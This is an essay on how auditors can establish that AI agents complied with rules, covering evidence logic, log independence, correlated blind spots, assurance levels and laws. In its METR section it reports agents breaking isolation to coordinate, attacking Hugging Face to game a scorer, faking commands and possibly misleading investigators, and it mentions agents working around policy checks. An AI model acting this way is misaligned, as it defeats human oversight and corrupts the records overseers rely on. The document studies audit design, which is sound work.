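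Some logicians regard such losses as a defect in the definition. *Virtual Group Knowledge on Topological Evidence Models* (Dos Santos Gomes, 2025) describes two earlier proposals for preventing them. Ramírez redefined individual knowledge, and Fernández redefined distributed knowledge. Under Fernández's definition, each member keeps only the arguments that their own evidence doesn't contradict, and the group then combines those arguments, so Alice and Bob do have distributed knowledge that Charles is guilty.

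Baltag and colleagues reply that people can't share only what they know, because they can't tell it apart from their other beliefs. Alice can't tell that the insurance evidence is true and the alibi false. She can share everything, and their definition then gives exactly what each member would know afterwards. This definition suits an audit team better because it describes what the team could report. The loss doesn't justify keeping evidence apart. Alice and Bob were right about Charles, but each one's evidence would have cast doubt on the other's case, and a defence lawyer with access to both would have found the problem.

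### From the auditor to the regulator to the public

A regulator usually receives a report instead of the auditor's evidence, and the public may receive only a single word, such as "pass". How much a reader learns from a pass depends on what else they know. From here on, "know" again has its strict sense, so from the pass alone the reader cannot rule out any state in which the auditor would have issued it.

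| What the auditor did before passing the firm | Worst case that a pass leaves open for the quarter's 10,000 emails |
|---|---|
| Matched every delivery to a grant in complete logs | No violations |
| Matched a random sample of 300 | 9,700 violations, though more than 100 would be unlikely |
| Read only the confirmations in the agent's chat interface | 10,000 violations |

If the regulator doesn't know which of these methods the auditor used, it must treat as possible every state that any of them would leave open. The regulator therefore learns no more from a pass than it would if it knew the auditor had used the weakest method it can't rule out, even if the auditor used a stronger one without disclosing it.

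The regulator can know that the firm complied without seeing the evidence. Only true claims can be known, so if the regulator knows that the auditor knows that the firm complied, the regulator knows it too. But a passed audit shows only that the auditor reported compliance. To conclude that the auditor knew it, the regulator has to rule out that the auditor read only a sample, used an incomplete log or took the firm's word. This requires knowing which records the auditor read, who wrote them and what was missing, though not necessarily what every record contained.

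Redaction can remove this information. Suppose the auditor writes: "We matched 9,960 emails to grants. The grant log for one hour is missing, so we could not check the other 40." If the firm deletes the second sentence, the rest is still true, but a reader who doesn't know how many emails the agent sent may conclude that the auditor checked them all. Deleting only the recipients' names would prevent readers from repeating the matching, but they could still see that 40 emails were not checked. A firm that needs to protect names could also use a zero-knowledge proof that every delivery has a matching grant, if someone built a system for it.

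The public may hear that the regulator has seen the full report. In Baltag and colleagues' model of this kind of sharing within a group, outsiders know that the sharing happened but don't see the evidence, so their own evidence is unchanged. The public may reasonably trust the regulator, but this trust depends on what the public knows about the regulator, not on anything it has learned about the email agent.

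A regulator can also know more than the auditor. It may have a complaint from someone who received an unapproved email, or records from other firms that show how common violations are. Combining this evidence with the auditor's report might let the regulator establish a violation that the auditor could not.

### Who writes each record

A regulator can avoid much of this uncertainty by agreeing on the evidence before the audit. Zhao calls a claim about an AI agent auditable when it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

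- the policy and its version;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records the auditor needs, which must be obtainable from named writers;
- the rule for deciding the verdict.

The firm's statement that "a person approves every external email" specifies none of these. Zhao rewrites it to claim that every external email with an attachment that the agent sent in March met version 3 of a policy called P-7. Under that policy, a signed-in person must approve a grant naming the recipient and the attachment's digital fingerprint before the agent sends the email. The new claim is narrower. It omits emails without attachments and allows one person to approve a batch.

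The auditor may reach one of three verdicts. The records contradict the claim if they establish a violation. They support it if they capture every action within its scope and each action complies. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor must name the missing record. A regulator who receives the report learns both the verdict and what the auditor relied on, which is stated in the claim and its worksheet.

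Zhao insists on naming who writes the records because this affects which histories the records fit. If they fit both a history in which the claim is true and one in which it is false, a decision rule that never errs must return "undecidable". Suppose the agent and the team that runs it write their own log, and may omit actions but never invent them. They could have left out an unapproved email, so the log alone can never establish that every email was approved.

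Signing the log doesn't solve this, since a signature protects only the entries that exist. Zhao cites a test in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into a log kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain, which links each entry to the one before so that later changes are visible, flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged them all.

Zhao applies the method to six common claims and lists what an auditor couldn't establish about each, even with all the required records.

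| Claim | Evidence required | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent in use is the one the firm documented | Identifiers in the run records for the model, its tools and its controls | Whether the model's documentation covers the system's controls |
| The firm logs every external action | A match, in both directions, with an independent record that every such action must reach | Whether an action bypassed every recorded path |
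| A person approves every external transmission | A grant from the authorization server that covers each action | What the approver understood, and who is legally responsible |
| The agent follows a stated policy | The policy's text and version, applied to the records for the previous two claims | Rules about meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information" |
| The logs are complete and tamper-proof | A checkpoint held by another party, and a record that the agent doesn't write | Whether the log is truly tamper-proof, and any event that no second record covers |
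| An evaluation shows that the agent catches excessive permissions | The version tested, and results for each data source against a trivial baseline | Whether the result holds in a new deployment |

The method relies on accurate logs written by parties the audited team does not control. If the team that runs the agent can also edit the gateway's log, the two logs are not independent. Zhao has not tested the method. A test would remove records from cases with known violations and count how often auditors reached the right verdict.

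### More auditors with the same blind spots

A second auditor adds to the group's knowledge only by ruling out a possible state that the first left open. Two auditors who read the same incomplete log will both miss the emails it omits. Ghanem and Al-Bander consider a less visible version of this problem, in which an AI agent audits another agent built on the same family of models.

The protocol grades an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three kinds of independence: who controls the auditor, how many technical components the auditor shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. If a company won't disclose which components are shared, the grade for shared components can't exceed 1.

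One of their examples is an agent that checks a company's purchases. The company's internal audit team repeats the checks with a second agent from the same model family, using logs that the provider controls. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate how many of the first agent's missed faults this audit would reveal:

1. Assume that the first agent misses 10 percent of faults, so it misses 100 out of 1,000.
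2. Assume that 90 percent of these misses have a cause that both agents share. The second agent therefore misses 90 of the 100 as well.
3. The second agent misses each of the other 10 with a probability of only about 1.1 percent, so it catches 9.9 of them on average.
4. Assume that the internal team reports a fault that the second agent catches with probability 0.6. The audit then reports 0.6 × 9.9, or about 5.9, of the original 100.

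The 5.9 percent figure applies to two of the example's four kinds of fault: a hidden instruction that suppresses a warning, and a duplicate invoice with a changed payee. The other two are an operator rewriting the log afterwards and the two agents secretly coordinating. In the model, the audit catches neither, because it can't detect tampering by someone who controls the logs.

Ghanem and Al-Bander say they assumed these inputs rather than measuring them. When they vary the shared portion of misses from 0.80 to 0.95 and the reporting probability from 0.4 to 0.8, the result ranges from 2.0 to 15.7 percent. They also leave out faults the human team would find through its own checks. The calculation shows how a large overlap in blind spots would weaken an audit, but it doesn't measure the overlap in real systems.

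Adding more agents from the same family doesn't help in this model, because they all miss the same 90 faults. This limit depends on the assumption that there are some faults every agent in the family is certain to miss. Ghanem and Al-Bander compare this assumption with one in which some faults are merely harder than others. They fit both models to an earlier finding that nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about two independent votes. A single reviewer misses 10 percent of faults in both models. With nine reviewers, the share that all of them miss is 4.64 percent in the first model and 0.94 percent in the second, where it keeps falling as the panel grows. Researchers can't tell which model is right from data on pairs of reviewers, so they would need to test panels of three or more.

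Until this is resolved, using a different kind of checker is safer than using a larger panel. A simple script that matches deliveries to grants doesn't use a language model, so it doesn't share the email agent's errors of judgment. It would still fail if it read the same incomplete log or if its author had misunderstood the rule.

Hiring an outside firm doesn't guarantee a different kind of checker. With the declared inputs, an outside firm using the audited agent's model family would report 8.9 percent of missed faults of the kind it was worst at finding. An internal team using a different model family, a rule-based checker and better-protected records would report 51.6 percent. The difference depends heavily on how much the rule-based checker and the different model family reduce shared misses, which nobody has measured for audits.

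### A crowd of unequal auditors

Another way to increase the number of auditors is to let a product's users do the checking. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Auditing Differentially Private Algorithms with Epistemically Disparate Herd* (Yang, Zhang and Zhu, 2024) models such a "herd audit" for claims about differential privacy. An algorithm is differentially private if changing one person's data can multiply the probability of any output by at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. A larger ε usually makes the results more accurate, so a developer has an incentive to promise one value and use a larger one.

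The developer moves first and chooses ε. An auditor from the user population then observes an output and reports whether the developer kept the promise. Auditors differ in a factor λ, which measures how hard it is for them to obtain information. Each auditor maximizes:

expected payoff − λ × information obtained.

Suppose a compliant algorithm is three times as likely as a non-compliant one to produce a given output. The auditor starts with even odds and loses one unit for either kind of wrong report. Yang and colleagues' formula puts the auditor's confidence that the developer complied at 51 percent when λ = 10, 62 percent when λ = 1, and 99 percent when λ = 0.1. Bayes's rule gives 75 percent confidence whatever the value of λ, so the formula measures how decisively an auditor judges the case rather than how likely the auditor is to be right.

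A dishonest developer chooses the ε that maximizes accuracy plus a weighted chance of passing the audit. If the auditor can't obtain information (λ is infinite), the auditor's report doesn't depend on the output, and the developer uses the largest ε available. Yang and colleagues conclude that herd audits are workable when information is easy to obtain. But they also remark in their analysis that a dishonest developer is more likely to break the promise when λ is small, which conflicts with their introduction and conclusion. The paper is therefore weak evidence that easier access deters violations. They also assume that a dishonest developer never keeps the promise exactly, so the game can show how far such a developer exceeds the promised ε, but not whether an audit would make the developer comply.

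The paper is about a crowd, but its game has only one auditor at a time and does not combine results. Yang and colleagues leave combining many audits with a central audit office to future work. Such an office would do better to collect the outputs users saw than their verdicts, because the verdict of a user with a high λ reflects little more than the user's prior opinion.

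## How deep an audit must go before it may report compliance

Few auditors can wait until they know, in the strict sense, that a firm complied before they put a conclusion in writing. Professional standards therefore require evidence strong enough to support the specific conclusion the auditor signs.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance. A review of a company's accounts gives limited assurance, and a full audit gives reasonable assurance. ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking things other than past accounts, such as emissions figures, uses the same two levels. For reasonable assurance, the auditor must gather enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low. Limited assurance permits a higher risk and usually takes less work. Brundage and colleagues note that aviation and the nuclear industry also use the idea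 of reasonable assurance.

An auditor giving limited assurance writes that nothing came to light to suggest that the accounts are materially wrong, whereas one giving reasonable assurance writes that the accounts are fair in all material respects.

The statement "we found no email without a grant" is mainly about the auditor's own checks. If an auditor reads ten of the agent's emails and finds a grant for each, the auditor knows the statement is true, even if thousands of other emails lacked a grant.

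An error is material if it is large enough to affect a reader's decisions. Materiality limits how much non-compliance an auditor may overlook in a favourable report, and assurance limits the risk of passing a firm that exceeds that amount. For the clean sample of 300 emails, the materiality limit is 1 percent, and the risk of passing a firm above that limit is at most about 5 percent.

### Four levels for AI developers

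Brundage and colleagues extend this scheme to four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the leading AI developers. Their cost figures are rough estimates.

| Level | Length and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor still takes on trust | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months. Queries to several versions of the model, with raw scores and written reasoning, and a little non-public information | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new cyberattacks | Most of what the company states | $300,000 to $600,000 |
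| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months. Partial access to the system's internals, samples of training logs, safety documents, staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure for one system | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years. Full access to all models, training data and relevant internal communications, with continuous monitoring | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
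| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections, physical tests of chips, several separate audit teams | The company kept agreed limits on training for dangerous capabilities, even allowing for attempts at evasion | That nobody has an evasion technique unknown to the designers of the checks | Several million dollars a year |

By January 2026, auditors had already piloted AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues, writing that month, expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year, but called AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible for the time being. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

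The fourth column explains most of the difference between the levels. An auditor who trusts something removes possible states without evidence. If A is the set of states in which the auditor's assumptions hold, then what the auditor has established is

E ∩ A ⊆ C,

which means that the firm complied if the assumptions are true. Moving up a level replaces some of these assumptions with checks. Brundage and colleagues expect audits at the two lower levels to catch mistakes but often to miss fraud, because an auditor who assumes honesty has set aside the states in which the company is lying.

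The levels grade conclusions about a whole company's risk, but a single compliance claim may need different evidence. Checking the claim about the quarter's emails, for example, takes two complete logs but not the agent's model weights. A regulator who required AAL-3 for every claim would demand a lot of access that is irrelevant to some of them.

Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to include the conditions under which it remains valid and to lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. They expect companies to have a chance to fix problems before the auditor publishes. That suits a finding about present safeguards, but it would be misleading for a claim about a past quarter, because a firm that adds an approval step in April still broke its rule in March.

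### The case for a verdict of "undetermined"

An assurance level tells a reader how far to trust a conclusion, but the auditor also needs a suitable set of conclusions to choose from. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, write the verdict on an AI agent's action as a list of five items:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ).

Here s is the action, c is the context in which the agent took it, ν is the finding under a stated policy, r is the person or component responsible, and σ is the record's protection against alteration.

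Nian and colleagues illustrate context with an agent that tries to send an email but is blocked by a policy check. The agent then changes the content, tries again and gets a person's approval. An auditor who sees only the final email and the customer records behind it can't tell whether the agent acted normally or worked around the check. They score σ from 0 to 3. At 0, anyone with access can change the record unnoticed. At 3, digital signatures let an outsider verify the record without relying on the system that produced it.

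Their formula allows only two values for ν, comply and violate, but when they explain how an auditor checks a policy, they, like Zhao, add a third value, undecidable from the record. They prove that if a record's format omits a field the policy requires, the policy is undecidable however many events the record contains. For example, if the grant log has no times, even ten million grants can't show that people approved the emails before the agent sent them.

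This result depends on what "requires" means. An auditor whose grant log lacks times cannot report compliance but can still report a violation, because an email with no grant at all breaks the rule.

If auditors can only pass or fail a firm, they have to choose one even when they can't tell whether it complied. Passing every unproven case rewards firms that lose their records, but failing every one means failing a firm that may have complied and only lost an hour of its log in a storage migration. Financial auditors can instead issue a disclaimer of opinion when they can't get enough evidence to form a view.

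The word "undetermined" covers two situations with different remedies. An auditor who has stopped after 500 of the 10,000 emails can read more, but if the server has lost the entries, the firm has to produce another record. Nian and colleagues reserve "undecidable" for the second situation. An audit report should make clear which one applies, since a reader might otherwise pay for more of the same checking when it can't help.

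A third verdict of "undetermined" could tempt a firm to keep poor records to avoid a verdict of "violation". A separate duty to keep records removes most of that temptation, because the auditor can then report that missing entries are themselves a violation. Keeping these records need not slow an agent much. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that checks each action beforehand and writes a tamper-evident record of it.

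The next table applies all this to the email agent. The pairings are an illustration and do not come from any published standard.

| What the auditor did | Strongest conclusion | Verdict on the quarter's 10,000 emails |
|---|---|---|
| Read all the confirmations in the agent's chat interface | Someone using a named account confirmed something in the chat | Undetermined |
| Matched 500 emails that the firm picked | Those 500 complied | Undetermined, but more reading would settle it |
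| Matched a random 300 from a complete delivery log and found a grant for each | At 95 percent confidence, fewer than 1 percent of the emails lacked a grant | Compliant if the rule tolerates 1 percent, otherwise undetermined |
| Matched 9,960 emails, with the grant log missing for the other 40 | 9,960 emails complied | Undetermined, and more reading of these logs won't settle it |
| Matched all 10,000, on the firm's word that both logs are complete and accurate | The firm complied if its word is good | Compliant, on a stated assumption |
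| Matched all 10,000 and confirmed independently that both logs are complete and accurate | The firm complied | Compliant |
| Found one email with no grant in a complete grant log | The firm broke its rule | Violation |

### Six days at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is a good example of how investigators word findings of different strength. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, tried to reconstruct what OpenAI's agents did, mostly between 7 and 13 July 2026. They had to decide how firmly to state each finding, as compliance auditors do, although they were not auditing compliance and gave no verdict on any rule.

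OpenAI had been testing its agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to break into software. Some of the tasks were impossible because of faults in the benchmark, and agents with such tasks began looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. METR's main findings are firm:

- About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, through a storage system for software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.
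- About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.
- The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

OpenAI at first allowed two days on site and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice. On the third visit they received 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. They also learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of one of the agents' projects, was an agent's name.

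To see how much they were missing, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90 percent of it. This sampling method is sound, but it can't show how much the agents communicated outside the board. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95 percent of the unsanctioned messages that went through the package system. METR found this consistent with its own understanding but did not investigate it carefully.

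The findings that something did not happen are weaker. The investigators saw agents try to edit or delete messages and did not see any succeed. They thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board materially, but could not rule it out. By 19 July, agents had obtained administrator rights over the machines that ran the package system, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained commands that agents had faked. All the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious, but METR acknowledges that a good enough forgery might leave no sign in a transcript.

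How firm a finding is depends on the kind of claim. One genuine exchange between two agents establishes that the isolation failed, but intact records, however many, cannot establish that nobody altered any record.

The investigators could not read everything themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the transcripts, spending about $400,000 in credits that OpenAI provided free. That amount is within Brundage and colleagues' cost estimate for an entire AAL-1 audit. Some copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident. The analysis ran to well over a thousand pages and contained errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. For example, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the model's summary did not make the deception clear. METR could not rule out that the model had misled it on purpose.

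The seven agreed questions covered which models were involved, their instructions, actions, and reasoning, any concealment or collaboration, and whether the benchmark had contributed. The investigators therefore drew no conclusion about whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and fixes were adequate. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either.

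OpenAI had the right to redact the published version of the report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 of them to be published. METR states at the top of the published report that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the report's conclusions. This statement helps readers judge how far the public evidence differs from what the investigators saw.

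METR took no payment, but it says that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some judgment calls in drafting and redaction. It stands by its substantive conclusions. In the comments on METR's report, posted on the forum LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one reader argues that an inquiry should not be called independent when the company controls redaction and future access. Another points out that OpenAI twice gave the investigators more data when the first set proved inadequate. The objection about independence is strongest for the questions that OpenAI kept out of scope. It is much weaker against the finding that the agents coordinated, because a company that withheld evidence would be more likely to hide such a finding than to create it.

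OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis, but METR's investigators did not see OpenAI's account before publication, and confirming it was outside their scope.

### What laws and commitments ask of auditors

The incident did not trigger mandatory reporting in California, according to Goyal and colleagues. The state's law, SB 53, defines reportable incidents narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, and these agents were being evaluated. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already asked companies to log such incidents and give independent researchers access to the worst ones.

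Illinois has gone further with Senate Bill 315, the first law in the United States to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Frontier-model developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must commission a compliance audit every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit duty begins on 1 January 2028. A developer that fails to have the audit done faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

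McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, describes the terms of the audit. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer beyond a fee that does not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted ones, under reasonable security arrangements. The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied".

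An auditor who applies that phrase must decide how far a developer can depart from the law and still comply substantially, which is a question of materiality, and how sure the auditor must be. The phrase might cover both a case where the auditor is almost certain that a developer came close to full compliance and a case where the auditor has only weak evidence that it complied fully.

The law also lets each developer set part of the standard. The Illinois General Assembly's text defines a "frontier AI framework" as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and each developer writes its own. An auditor can test a commitment like "we run these six evaluations before each release" far more easily than "we take appropriate steps before each release". So if an audit covers adherence to the framework, vague protocols make a developer's violations harder to detect.

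Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office, a public body within the European Commission, may evaluate a general-purpose AI model to investigate systemic risks, or to assess compliance when the documents it has obtained are not enough. It may appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API or further technical means, including source code. Article 92 allows the office to investigate when it has a reason, whereas Illinois requires an audit every year whether or not anyone suspects a problem.

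In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Goyal and colleagues contrast a few embedded evaluators, who have a great deal of access, with a larger group of outside auditors, who have less access but more independence. METR's remarks about its judgment calls suggest that independence is a real concern even after six days on site. The concern would presumably be greater for evaluators embedded for months, unless their right to stay and to publish doesn't depend on the company's goodwill.

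### The duty to look

An auditor can check very little and still write a report in which every sentence is true. Courts have long dealt with the related problem of people who avoid learning facts they would then have to act on. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, tries to measure when a company should count as knowing a fact, based on how easily its information systems could find it.

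Each procedure that could answer a question receives a score between 0 and 1:

score = (1 − ε) / (1 + t/τ).

Here t is the expected effort the procedure takes, for example in hours, and τ is a reference level of effort that depends on the context. The total error rate ε combines mistakes in finding the records, summarizing them and verifying the result. The company's score for a fact is the score of its best available procedure, and the company counts as knowing the fact if this score reaches a threshold.

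Suppose the email firm has a script that matches the two logs in one hour with a 2 percent error rate, and the reference cost is ten hours. The script scores 0.98/1.1, or 0.89. If the firm could only match the logs by hand, taking 100 hours and making no errors, the score would be 1/11, or 0.09. Perrier connects such scores to categories that lawyers already use.

| Legal category | Condition in Perrier's model | How the email firm might meet it |
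|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | The company ran a procedure whose score is high even on cautious estimates of its errors | It runs the script and sees that an email has no grant |
| Constructive knowledge | It had a procedure with a high enough score but didn't run it | It never runs the script |
| Wilful blindness | It knew that the fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided a cheap, nearly certain check | After a complaint, a manager tells staff not to run the script |
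| Recklessness | It relied on a procedure despite clear evidence that it was unreliable | It relies on chat confirmations after learning that many have no grant behind them |
| Negligence | It failed to maintain systems that could find important facts | It keeps its grants in a form that nobody can search |

Perrier illustrates the model with a simulation of two companies that search the same 62 documents for answers to four questions. The first used a keyword search, while the second searched by meaning and had a language model check the result. With the threshold at 0.7, the second company scored 0.83 on every question. The first missed relevant documents on two questions and scored 0 on both.

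On the other two questions, the keyword search found everything in about six seconds but scored only 0.62 and 0.63, so the company did not count as knowing the answers. These scores imply a reference time of ten seconds, at which even a perfect search must finish within 4.3 seconds to pass. Perrier presents the simulation as a toy, but it shows how much the result can depend on a number that a court or regulator would have to choose.

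The formula has a deeper problem as a definition of knowledge. A script that reveals whether email 7 had a grant works equally well either way, so "email 7 had a grant" and "email 7 had no grant" receive the same score. If that score is high, the company counts as knowing both. Perrier's own medical device example runs into this problem, because it assigns a low score when a reliable test finds a defect. The score makes more sense as a measure of how easily a company could find out whether something is true.

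The effort a check takes also seems out of place in the test for actual knowledge. A firm that spends 100 hours matching emails by hand and finds a violation knows about it. Effort matters for constructive knowledge, where the issue is whether the firm should have looked. But the formula counts only the procedures a firm already has, so a firm with worse systems has less constructive knowledge. Perrier avoids this in an example about a bank by counting a better fraud detector that the bank could have built, and a workable rule would need to do the same.

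With these repairs, the idea suits auditors as well as the firms that Perrier has in mind. Suppose an auditor reads only the chat confirmations and reports that nothing came to light. The report is true, but the auditor had no good reason to stop there if a one-hour script would have compared the deliveries with the grants. The effort a check takes matters as well as its result, because leaving out a quick and reliable check is much harder to defend than leaving out one that takes a year. In the terms of *Knowledge on a Budget*, the auditor should set the objection budget high enough to cover every check that a reasonable auditor would consider quick.

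### Strict and lenient standards

If auditors could report compliance only after ruling out every state in which the company broke its rule, the email firm could still pass, because auditors can settle its claim from the logs, but a company that claims to manage all its serious risks could not. Even an AAL-2 audit assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor, and the levels that drop this assumption were not yet practical when Brundage and colleagues proposed them. Careful and careless developers would get the same result under this standard, and neither would gain from letting auditors in.

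A lenient standard has a similar fault. If auditors accept most of a company's statements without checking them, a company that hides a problem passes as easily as one that has none. Brundage and colleagues reply that an AAL-1 audit still provides meaningful evidence compared with a company's self-assessment. That is a fair reason to do such audits, but not to report the result as "compliant" without qualification.

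Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, discuss software that would check AI systems for compliance automatically. They consider a false finding of compliance especially harmful, because nobody then makes the necessary repairs. A false finding of non-compliance leads to unnecessary repairs, which might even put a compliant system in breach.

A calculation shows how allowing a third verdict, "undetermined", changes the auditor's choice. Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that the firm complied. Suppose wrongly reporting either compliance or non-compliance does 100 units of harm, and reporting "undetermined" does 5, through delay and further checking.

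- With two verdicts, the auditor does least expected harm by reporting whichever is more likely, so a firm passes even at p = 0.51.
- With three, the auditor should report compliance only if 100(1 − p) is less than 5, which requires p above 0.95. By the same reasoning, a finding of violation requires p below 0.05.

If a false finding of compliance does 500 units of harm, as Marino and Lane's view might suggest, the threshold for reporting compliance rises to 0.99. With the third verdict, a regulator can therefore demand strong evidence for a pass without treating every firm that falls short as a violator.

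The harm assigned to an "undetermined" verdict matters as much as the other figures. Raising it from 5 units to 20 lowers the bar for reporting compliance from 0.95 to 0.80. If it is zero, an auditor who is less than certain should always report "undetermined". Auditors worried about their own liability may favor that verdict anyway. To counter this, a regulator can require every undetermined verdict to name the missing evidence, as Zhao proposes, and to estimate what it would take to get it.

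This supports a rule about wording, though not a single depth that every audit must reach. An auditor should write "complied" without qualification only when the evidence meets the bar for that particular claim and no easy, reliable check remains undone. If the conclusion depends on an assumption, such as the completeness of a log, the same sentence should state it. A shallower audit can still be worth paying for if the auditor reports only what they checked. For example, "We matched 300 randomly chosen emails to grants and found none missing" is useful, and a reader can see that 9,700 emails remain unchecked.
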